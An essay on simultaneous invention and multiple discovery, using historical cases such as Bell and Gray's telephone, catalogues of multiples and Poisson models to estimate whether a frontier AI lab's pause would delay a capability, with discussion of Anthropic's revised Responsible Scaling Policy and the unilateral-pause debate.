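# Simultaneous invention, innovation races and whether a leading AI lab could be replaced

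## What does it mean to say that an AI lab is replaceable?

Inventors and research groups are usually working on the same problems as others, so if one stops, very little may change. Sociologists and historians of science have studied this kind of replaceability for about a century, largely to find out how much great discoveries depend on great individuals. For AI, the question is whether a given capability, such as a model that can do a research engineer's job, would arrive later if one leading developer stopped work, or whether another developer would reach it at about the same time.

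The companies at issue are the frontier labs, developers whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The best Chinese developers may also qualify, depending on how close their models must be to the most capable ones.

### Timing effects and identity effects

Removing one contestant can change when a capability first exists (the timing effect) and who develops it first (the identity effect). The counterfactual delay is the timing effect in months or years, calculated as the date without the contestant minus the date with it.

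Suppose lab A would reach some capability in March and lab B in July. If A were removed and B carried on exactly as before, B would get there first, four months later than A would have. Removing B instead would change neither the date nor the winner. More generally, if the leader would reach the capability at $t_1$ and the runner-up at $t_2$, removing the leader delays it by $t_2 - t_1$, and removing any other lab doesn't delay it at all.

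The four-month estimate assumes that B carries on "exactly as before". If B was learning from A's releases, it could not have released in July without A's March release, and the true delay is longer than four months. If B hires A's researchers and rents A's computers, the delay is shorter. B may also respond strategically to A's departure, either by working harder or by relaxing. The follower lag, which is the observed gap between two labs' releases, is therefore not the same as the counterfactual delay. The delay also depends on how A leaves, because a lab that pauses but keeps its staff and chips takes more out of the field than one that goes bankrupt and sells its assets.

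"Replaceable" can therefore mean that a lab makes little difference to when a technology is developed, or that it makes little difference to who controls it. A lab might be replaceable in the first sense but not the second.

### The telephone

The telephone is the standard example. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf in Boston, and Elisha Gray, an engineer with a long record in telegraphy, both came to it while trying to make a telegraph wire carry more messages. On 14 February 1876, Bell's side filed a patent application for a device that could transmit speech, and Gray's side filed a caveat, a notice that entitled an inventor to hear of rival applications. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) describes the electrical transmission of speech as a well-known target that many people, including Thomas Edison, were working on. Going by the filing dates, Bell's absence would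 not have delayed the telephone.

Bell's absence would have changed who owned the industry, though. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) traces the patent fight that decided this. Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, set up a telephone arm in 1878, a year after the Bell Telephone Company began, and gave it patents from Gray, Edison and the physicist Amos Dolbear. It soon overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago. Bell's company sued, and late in 1879 Western Union settled, leaving the telephone business and giving up exclusive rights to its telephone patents in return for a minority stake. Then in June 1881 a federal judge in Boston interpreted Bell's patent as covering any transmission of speech by electricity. This included the improved transmitters of Edison and others, without which the telephone was not commercially viable. Bell's company brought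 some 600 infringement suits, and it and its successor AT&T dominated American telephony until late in the twentieth century. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have developed inside a telegraph company, most likely Western Union.

The shared filing date somewhat understates how much Bell's absence would have delayed the telephone, because it is weak evidence of when either man's work was ready. *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that Bell had written up his idea over the previous autumn and winter and filed after some delay, while Gray filed his caveat during a trip to Washington for other business. Neither man had a working telephone at the time. Bell got his to carry speech in March 1876, but Gray stayed focused on telegraphy and did not build his promptly, so nobody knows how long he would have taken without Bell. Western Union's entry in 1878 does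 not settle the question, since Bell's patent had been public for two years by then. There would have been some delay, but my judgment is that months seem likelier than many years, because several capable people were close to a known goal.

There is also a dispute about whether Bell and Gray worked independently. Gray's caveat described a transmitter that used a conducting liquid to vary the current. Bell's patent contained a similar description, which was missing from a version he had notarized shortly before applying. His opponents alleged that he or his lawyers had taken it from Gray with help from inside the Patent Office. Beauchamp rates the evidence of wrongdoing from very thin to fairly plausible, and notes that the examiner who handled both filings owed one of Bell's lawyers a good deal of money. The dispute matters a lot when counting independent discoveries, since a copied idea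 should count once. It hardly affects what would have happened without Bell, because Gray had the liquid transmitter either way.

### Multiples and singletons

A multiple, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently. A singleton is a discovery or invention with only one recorded maker. Drawing on surveys of hundreds of important technologies, Lemley concludes that singletons are not the normal case, contrary to most people's intuition. Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the "residual cases" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

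We can't safely infer from this that "someone else would have done it anyway". *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) counts a discovery as a multiple even when one scientist unknowingly repeated what another had found years before. A second discoverer therefore shows that the first had little effect on timing only if the second came soon after. Singletons can make a discoverer look less replaceable than they were, because once a result is public, most people who were close to it stop or build on it. The record then shows one discoverer even if the next was a month away.

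Merton also saw that the number of people at work matters. Historians of a multiple usually know who succeeded but not how many others were trying, so they cannot say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of researchers, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was arguing against the idea that duplicated research is wasted, but the point also applies to a field with four or five serious contestants. Losing one of five removes a much larger share of the field than losing one of fifty.

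### The claim that stopping alone changes nothing

The usual argument for carrying on is that if one lab stops, others will not, so its restraint changes only who gets there first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put a version of this argument into company policy. The first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy always left room to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do on its own from what it recommends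 for the whole industry.

Anthropic gives the reasoning in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the edition that took effect in July. It describes a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on many developers, so if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

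Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons for the change: tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the security measures.

Anthropic's argument is mostly about who would lead. Anthropic predicts that less careful developers would take over the lead, but doesn't estimate how much later they would get to where it would have been. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a pause by Anthropic would delay a dangerous capability by several months. Whether the pause was worth it would then depend on whether the good that could be done in those months outweighed the harm of having someone else in the lead.

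In the policy's appendix, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic thus treats its own restraint as worth something when $t_2 - t_1$ is large and binds itself much less when the gap is small, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. When an appeal to what rivals would do anyway plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

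Other labs have taken a similar position. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within a single day in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the labs could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation.

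Irving (2026) takes the opposing view in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, arguing that one frontier lab should stop training frontier models on terms it sets itself. The lab would move its capability researchers to alignment (making models behave as intended) and to products instead of dismissing them, and it would resume training if nobody followed. The plan requires only some chance that rivals will pause in response, so the lab need not be irreplaceable. The promise to resume limits the downside if they don't. Irving also rejects the idea that companies would find it easier to agree on a conditional pause than to pause alone, because an agreement would oblige them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which he thinks companies rarely do.

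Irving was answering the essayist Scott Alexander, who opposes a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to Vitalik Buterin (2026) in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful systems as early as they can, use their lead to make them safe, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin dislikes this plan. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a lab's restraint cannot affect timing. If a lab has a six-month lead to use on safety, its absence would, to a first approximation, delay the capability by six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues against Alexander that pushing capabilities forward uses up time that everyone else needs.

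### Why history comes into it

None of these writers can point to a case in which a leading lab stopped. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) noted that in September 2026 the heads of the leading labs were all still building the systems they said they feared. Measuring replaceability cleanly would require a frontier lab to stop for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology, and to keep its people and computers from going to rivals. Even then, an observer would see only when a capability arrived, and would have to estimate when it would have arrived had the lab continued.

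The usual way to make a starting estimate for a new case is to use a base rate, which is how often, or by how much, something happened in a set of past cases. That set is called the reference class, and the choice of class can strongly affect the estimate. Nineteenth-century patents offer plenty of cases, but workshop inventors were numerous and needed little money. Very expensive projects with a handful of possible entrants look more like frontier AI, but there are few of them to count.

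Three bodies of research bear on whether a lab is replaceable. Catalogues of multiples can show how often there was a second discoverer and, where the dates are good, how far behind the second one was. Economists' work on innovation races, in which the first to invent something gains most of the reward (the patent race is the standard case), deals with what rivals do when a contestant leaves. Lemley suggests that the fear of losing may speed up invention, so a departure could slow those who remain. Studies of inventors and research groups that disappeared, through death or dismissal for example, can measure the resulting loss of output, know-how and help with other people's work.

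## How often do independent people make the same discovery?

In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber published an influential paper describing the history of invention as a long chain of parallel cases. Five years later, working mostly from histories of science, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier) and the telephone. Merton's 1961 collection had 264 cases, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand.

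The historian John Hedley Brooke thought that one of Merton's more plausible arguments that singletons are the exception came from how scientists behave. They worry a lot about priority, which makes sense if they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon, and singletons would then be "merely forestalled multiples". Merton also pointed to the physicist Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death and that other people made them again. These rediscoveries are better evidence than most multiples, because nobody could have heard that Cavendish had succeeded and stopped looking.

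Merton's thesis is hard to refute, however, because when only one person made a discovery, others might have made it independently if it had not been published first. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling the thesis "apparently incorrigible".

Merton still saw a place for genius. He thought that other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, each contributing a part. Similarly, other groups might be able to produce each of an AI lab's results, even if no single rival could produce them all.

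None of these catalogues shows what share of discoveries are multiples, because nobody counted the discoveries that were left off. A list of 264 multiples could be nine-tenths of all discoveries or one in a thousand. The growth from 148 cases to 1,434 mostly shows that people kept looking. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to choose a set of discoveries without regard to whether they are multiples, then count the multiples in it. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to do this.

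### Rates for scientific papers

In the spring of 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work, or "scooped" them. Of these, 63% said it had happened at least once, and 16% more than once. When Hagstrom asked about their current research, 1.2% said that someone had already scooped them. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, which gives a chance of about 2.5% per project. This is roughly consistent with the career figure, because at that rate a scientist would have a 63% chance of being scooped at least once in about 40 projects.

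Structural biology offers better data. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and normally submit each structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that usually keeps it confidential until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2020) used these submissions to identify teams working on the same structure without having seen each other's results. Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017.

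This is probably the most trustworthy of the estimates, because the archive covers nearly the whole field and includes the loser's work as well as the winner's. It omits teams that heard about a rival and gave up before submitting anything, so the share of proteins that more than one team seriously worked on must be somewhat higher.

Deryc Painter and colleagues listed the technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011. A new word in this field usually signals a concept borrowed from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Some of these probably came from one author publishing twice, and Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible.

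Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 of these "twins". Many have similar wording, and journals often printed them back to back, which editors sometimes do to acknowledge a tie. Dividing the number of twins by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives less than 0.04%, but most of those papers may not have been eligible. Each twin needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. Clancy couldn't tell how many papers met these conditions. If one in ten did, the rate would be about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred did, it would be nearly 4%. Bikard's twins are therefore weak evidence of how common ties are, though they are useful for studying what happens after one.

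### Rates for inventions

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. When two applicants claimed substantively the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divided that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same years and got 0.02%. That percentage includes every decision, even the 3.5% in which the office ruled that the two inventions did not conflict.

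A looser test on the same patent system gives a figure hundreds of times higher. When examiners reject an application because it isn't new, they cite the earlier patent. Cotropia and Schwartz took 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used slightly more than 200,000 of them, about 14%, to reject applications filed between 2008 and 2017. The overlap is often partial, because a patent contains several claims and applicants have reason to ask for too much at first. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections defeat the whole application, which lowers the figure to about 8% per decade.

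He rightly puts little weight on the 8%. The figure includes people who copied an earlier patent and failed to disguise it, and leaves out people who would have reinvented something but dropped the idea after searching the records.

The highest rates come from famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, the writer Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from the years 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which lists only those whose effect on history was "profound, global, and enduring". He searched the history of each one for other inventors and found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them (55%). In 72 of those cases (38% of the whole list), more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

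The other 33 rest on weaker evidence. Potter counted serious attempts that failed if the approach could plausibly have worked. For example, other chemists tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. Potter also counted descriptions of a workable mechanism, such as the patent Julius Lilienfeld filed in 1926 for something like a transistor. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time.

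The 38% figure is better for judging whether an inventor was replaceable, because someone who only described a device might never have produced it. It covers cases such as the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed independently in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. Potter found little variation between types of invention, such as electrical, chemical and medical. The overall rate also changed little between 1800 and 1970, although the share of inventions with several successes may have fallen in the twentieth century.

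| Study | What counts as a multiple | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | A patent-office decision between rival applicants | 6.3 million successful US applications | 0.02% |
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports being scooped | Research projects under way in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Two teams solve closely related proteins | Proteins in the archive, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
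| Painter and colleagues | Two papers bring in the same word in one year | 3,488 new technical words | 5.6% |
| Cotropia and Schwartz, as adjusted by Clancy | A patent blocks a later application | 1.4 million US patents | At most 8% per decade |
| Potter, strict count | Several successes or near-successes | About 190 major inventions | 38% |
| Potter, full count | Also failed attempts and workable descriptions | About 190 major inventions | 55% |

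### Important targets attract more people

Much of the gap between 0.02% and 55% probably comes from differences in the problems inventors were working on. Most patents solve small problems that few people care about, while Potter's list is full of problems that many people were trying to solve, such as steel that rusted or miners' lamps that set off explosions. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first ran his.

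The cleanest evidence for this again comes from proteins. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using only facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many papers had already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Clancy reports that proteins with higher predicted citations had many more groups working on them. The busiest cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

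The prediction uses only earlier facts, which matters because two teams publishing on the same protein may themselves make it better known. A simple comparison of citations could therefore confuse cause and effect, though it points the same way. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in the next five years, against 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had scooped them, even after allowing for how many papers they had published. Patent examiners also use a patent to block later applications more often when it is valuable, as judged by citations, renewals and lawsuits.

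Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas but not in the details. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will have been working on them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of simultaneous invention is still high. He concedes that this is weak evidence unless someone separates the inventions that looked important in advance from those that did not. This is less of a concern for frontier AI, because the labs and their rivals know which capabilities they want.

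Importance explains only part of the gap. Historians have searched the telephone's history for forgotten rivals, but nobody does this for an ordinary patent, and Potter notes that people mostly don't write about lesser inventions. If someone spent a day looking for precursors to each of 190 randomly chosen patents, they would probably find them for far more than 0.02%. The studies also allow different amounts of time between discoveries. Painter and colleagues required two papers in the same year, whereas Lilienfeld's patent came 22 years before Bell Labs tried to patent the transistor.

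A valuable target also doesn't guarantee a second discoverer if few people have the means to reach it. Whitty suggests that heavy mathematical machinery makes simultaneous proofs less likely, because the few people who can use it tend to coordinate. His example is a conjecture about colouring graphs, which two sets of mathematicians made independently in about 1977, when graph colouring was a busy field. The proof was harder, and came in 1998 from Tom Fowler, a doctoral student working with a leading exponent of a difficult new method. Whitty thinks the chance of a simultaneous proof was very remote. Frontier AI is a target that everyone values, as the reaper was, but few can afford to pursue it.

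### When are two results the same?

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that many supposed cases of people independently making the same invention are different inventions that share a broad name. The light bulb is an example. Ogburn and Thomas credited the incandescent light to Jobard in 1838 and Starr in 1846, and did not mention Edison. Potter pairs Edison with Joseph Swan, and Clancy adds Alexander Lodygin in Russia. Lemley holds that Edison found a better filament, a bamboo fibre, for a lamp by Sawyer and Man, and did not invent the bulb. All of them made a wire or fibre glow by passing current through it. Whether that counts as the same invention depends on whether the lamp had to be practical, because many of the earlier ones worked but were of little use.

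Lemley uses the light bulb in an argument about patents. He thinks patent law should encourage extraordinary inventions that society wouldn't otherwise expect to get, which is hard to reconcile with giving the first inventor exclusive rights to something others were about to produce. In a critique of his article, John Howells and Ron Katznelson dispute his reading of the historical cases and deny that they show simultaneous invention is the norm.

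How alike two inventions must be depends on the purpose of the comparison. A patent court needs to know whether Edison's filament differed from Sawyer and Man's. Someone asking whether the world would have had electric light without Edison only needs to know whether anyone else was developing a usable lamp, and Swan was. "A model that can do a research engineer's job" is also a broad label, and two labs might build one using quite different methods. Schmookler's objection therefore weakens claims about who invented what more than it weakens estimates of replaceability. It still has some force, because a broad label can cover unusable demonstrations as well as usable products.

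It is harder to say what the function of a scientific theory was. Ogburn and Thomas listed five people who discovered the conservation of energy in the 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought this was the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon built the theory, and not really one discovery. Whitty hopes for more precision in mathematics, where one can compare individual theorems, but even there the match can be loose. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a founding result of complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. At about the same time, Leonid Levin in Moscow found something that Whitty calls "roughly equivalent".

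Li and colleagues tried to test for sameness on a large scale, using a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let $N_i$ be the number of later papers that cite it but not its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. The index is then

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper but not the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They counted several of these papers as one multiple discovery if the papers had displaced the same most-cited reference.

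The subtitle of their paper describes breakthroughs as "Multiple, Not Singular", but they report no rate. They found that the sizes of these groups follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few displaced references have very many successors. This conflicts with the Poisson model that Merton used for the same purpose. As evidence that the papers in a group address the same problem, they report that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. That is a weak test, because the fields are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and two papers in such a field can cite the same predecessor without containing the same discovery.

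One of their own examples shows the difficulty. On this measure, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. Church and Turing are a good example of a multiple, since both proved that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic. But mathematicians still need Gödel's theorem, which is a different result. He proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

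The index also tends to miss the clearest simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if one twin paper cites the other, every later paper that cites both moves from $N_i$ to $N_j$. That single citation can in principle take the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, on the same day, and each cited the other. Their papers score −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass scores −0.27, and the rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout scores 0.15. All four scores would fall below the cutoff that Li and colleagues used, although the two studies drew on different databases.

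Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the whole citation network to find papers that later researchers use in the same way. It produced 18,417 candidate pairs of physics papers, each pair published within a single year. The researchers then checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Judging by their authors' acknowledgements, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries. Another 30 came from authors who had split one finding across several publications, and the remaining 16 were neither. Fewer than half of the papers checked were therefore multiples in Merton's sense, which is a good reason to distrust automated counts that nobody has checked by hand.

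### How independent were they?

Copying can look like a multiple discovery. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter left out cases that seemed purely derivative, but he kept inventors who may have known of other efforts and generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, so some of his 105 cases are probably less independent than they look. Li and colleagues treat as independent two 1953 papers on the double helix, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model.

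A change in patent rules gives a rough measure of how much overlap occurs because inventors don't know about each other's work. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applicants just before and after the change. According to Clancy, they found that earlier publication cut the number of later applications that clashed with pending ones by 5–15%. In the other cases, the second applicant could have found the first one's work by searching, but may not have.

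Even people who never saw each other's work usually drew on the same earlier work. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Whitty recounts that both depended on a breakthrough Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had made in 2005, after almost twenty years of stalemate. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland look far more independent. Their accounts of what are now called the Bernoulli numbers appeared posthumously, in 1712 and 1713.

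If Zhang had dropped out, Maynard could still have proved the result, but without the 2005 breakthrough both might have been stuck for years. A multiple is evidence that one of the finishers was replaceable, but it isn't evidence either way about the person who supplied the idea they shared. Similarly, if an AI lab reaches a capability at the same time as a rival, but both relied on a method the lab had released two years earlier, the tie makes the lab look more replaceable than it was.

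Wars have occasionally cut scientists off from one another long enough to show what they discover separately. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85% from its pre-war level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. Clancy takes this as a sign that the two groups were moving on to different problems instead of making the same discoveries.

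The Cold War separated Soviet and Western scientists for longer. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that the total number of mathematics papers, and of citations to them, did not change much when Soviet work became freely available. Possibly both sides already had the most important ideas, either because those ideas had crossed the Iron Curtain or because each side had found them independently.

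Researchers thus seem to stay on the same problems partly because they can read each other's work. This makes it harder to apply any of these rates to labs that follow one another closely. Such labs will often reach the same result at nearly the same time, but some of that overlap occurs because the others were following the lab whose absence is in question.

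## What is the chance that someone else would have succeeded?

In Potter's strict count, 38% of major inventions had several successes or near-successes. The chance that someone else would have succeeded without a given inventor is a different quantity, and estimating it from that share requires a model of how researchers come to work on the same discovery.

The simplest model comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he pictured a thousand blindfolded people each grabbing an apple at random from a tree that holds a thousand. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none. The people are researchers, the apples are discoveries within reach, and an apple with two or more hands on it is a multiple discovery.

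Let $\mu$ be the average number of people who reach an apple. If there are many people, and each has only a small chance of reaching any particular apple, the number $K$ who reach it follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

In Price's tree $\mu = 1$. On average, nobody picks 368 of the apples, one person picks each of another 368, two people share each of 184, three share each of 61, and four or more share each of the last 19. So 632 apples are picked, and 42% of those are multiples. But only 368 of the thousand people have an apple to themselves, so for any given discoverer there is a 63% chance that at least one other person also succeeded.

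The two percentages differ because a discovery made by three people counts once in a list of discoveries and three times in a list of discoverers. The share of discoveries that are multiples is $1-\mu/(e^{\mu}-1)$, while the chance that a given discoverer had a backup is $1-e^{-\mu}$. The second number is the relevant one for replacing a particular inventor or lab. On this model, Potter's 38% corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.9 and a backup chance of 59%. Hill and Stein's 2.9% of proteins corresponds to a backup chance of a little under 6%, roughly double, because nearly all multiples are pairs when they are this rare.

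### Estimating the discoveries nobody made

Price chose $\mu = 1$ for illustration. Simonton later tried to estimate $\mu$ from the catalogues of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, which list multiples but omit singletons and the discoveries that everyone missed. An estimate is still possible because, under the Poisson formula, $\mu$ also determines the relative frequency of multiples of different sizes. For example, there should be $\mu/3$ times as many trios as pairs.

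Merton's 264 cases include 179 pairs and 51 trios. A rough fit to those two counts puts $\mu$ at about 0.85, which gives a 57% chance that someone else would have made a given discoverer's discovery. Extending the same curve downwards implies about 420 singletons in addition to Merton's cases, and about 490 discoveries that were within reach but that nobody made.

Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the sizes of multiples in both catalogues. Contrary to Merton, he concluded that if discoveries are improbable enough to leave "a large proportion of total failures", the existence of multiples doesn't show that progress is inevitable, and what gets discovered is partly luck. This much luck also counts against the theory that progress depends on great geniuses. In a second paper,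 Simonton used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, genius and the zeitgeist (the idea that discoveries come when the times are ripe). Chance was the best explanation, followed by the zeitgeist.

The estimate of missed discoveries is much less reliable than the fit to the catalogues, because it extrapolates the curve to where there is no data. The fit is also sensitive to what the catalogues leave out. Simonton suspected that they miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If Merton had missed half of the pairs and none of the trios, $\mu$ would fall to 0.43 and the backup chance to 35%. Finding more multiples could therefore make discoverers look less replaceable, because the fit depends on the ratio of larger groups to pairs.

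Historians can also leave people out of a group of simultaneous discoverers. The literature describes Kuratowski's theorem, about which networks can be drawn flat without crossing lines, as a simultaneous discovery by Kuratowski and the Americans Frink and Smith. Whitty notes that Pontryagin and Alexandrov in Moscow and Menger in Vienna knew it too. This error lowers the estimate of $\mu$, so the two kinds of omission partly offset each other, by an unknown amount.

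### Crowded and empty targets

Real researchers choose targets where the prize looks big rather than at random, so $\mu$ differs from target to target, and this changes the answer a lot.

Suppose half of all targets have $\mu = 0.2$ and half have $\mu = 3$. The average is 1.6, and if every target had that value, a given discoverer would have an 80% chance of a backup. With the uneven split the chance is about 90%. Fifteen out of every sixteen discoverers are on the crowded targets, where the chance is 95%, and only one in sixteen is on an empty one, where it is 18%:

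$$\tfrac{1}{16}(1-e^{-0.2})+\tfrac{15}{16}(1-e^{-3})\approx 0.90$$

However, 43% of the targets go unreached in the uneven case, compared with 20% in the even one. Crowding therefore makes the typical discoverer more replaceable but leaves more gaps elsewhere. When the kind of target is known, the figure for that kind (95% or 18%) is a better estimate than the 90% average.

In the same example, an analyst who applied Simonton's method to only the pairs and trios from these targets would estimate $\mu$ at about 2.8 and conclude that researchers had missed 6% of the discoveries within reach, when they had missed 43%. Nearly all the multiples come from the crowded half, so a catalogue of multiples contains very little information about the empty half.

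Merton's list suggests that variation of this kind is real. Given his 51 trios, a Poisson distribution with $\mu$ at 0.85 predicts about 11 groups of four and about two larger groups. The list has 17 of each. Because pairs and trios make up 87% of the list, a Poisson curve can account for most of the variation in the counts and still badly underestimate the number of large groups. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's 1,434 multiples, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 they identified in a database of citations.

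Differences in $\mu$ would produce a long tail, but so would labels that each cover several discoveries, or discoverers who prompted one another. Li and colleagues still take the tail as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. That doesn't follow, because in the example above crowded targets produce many large groups even though nobody reaches 43% of the targets.

### What happens if the others keep trying

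The Poisson counts include only people who succeeded before they heard that someone else had. If the discoverer had never published, some of the people who stopped would have kept going, so the true chance of eventual replacement must be higher.

Clancy roughly estimates how much higher. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2–3% chance of being scooped in that time. If the researcher drops it and the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is $0.97^{20}$ to $0.98^{20}$, or 54–67%. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% covers both years, the probability rises to 74–82%. For an important idea with a 10% chance of being scooped each year, it is only 12%.

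These figures assume that the risk is constant over time and the same for every idea. Clancy points out that it could rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around a missing idea, or fall as the field moves on to other things. If, instead of all ideas facing the same risk, a fifth of projects were contested and faced a 10% risk each year while the rest faced 1%, the average risk would be 2.8%. That average would suggest a 57% chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years. The correct figure would be 68%, the weighted average of 12% for the contested projects and 82% for the others. A survey of scooped scientists can only give the average risk, and a frontier lab's main targets surely belong with the contested projects.

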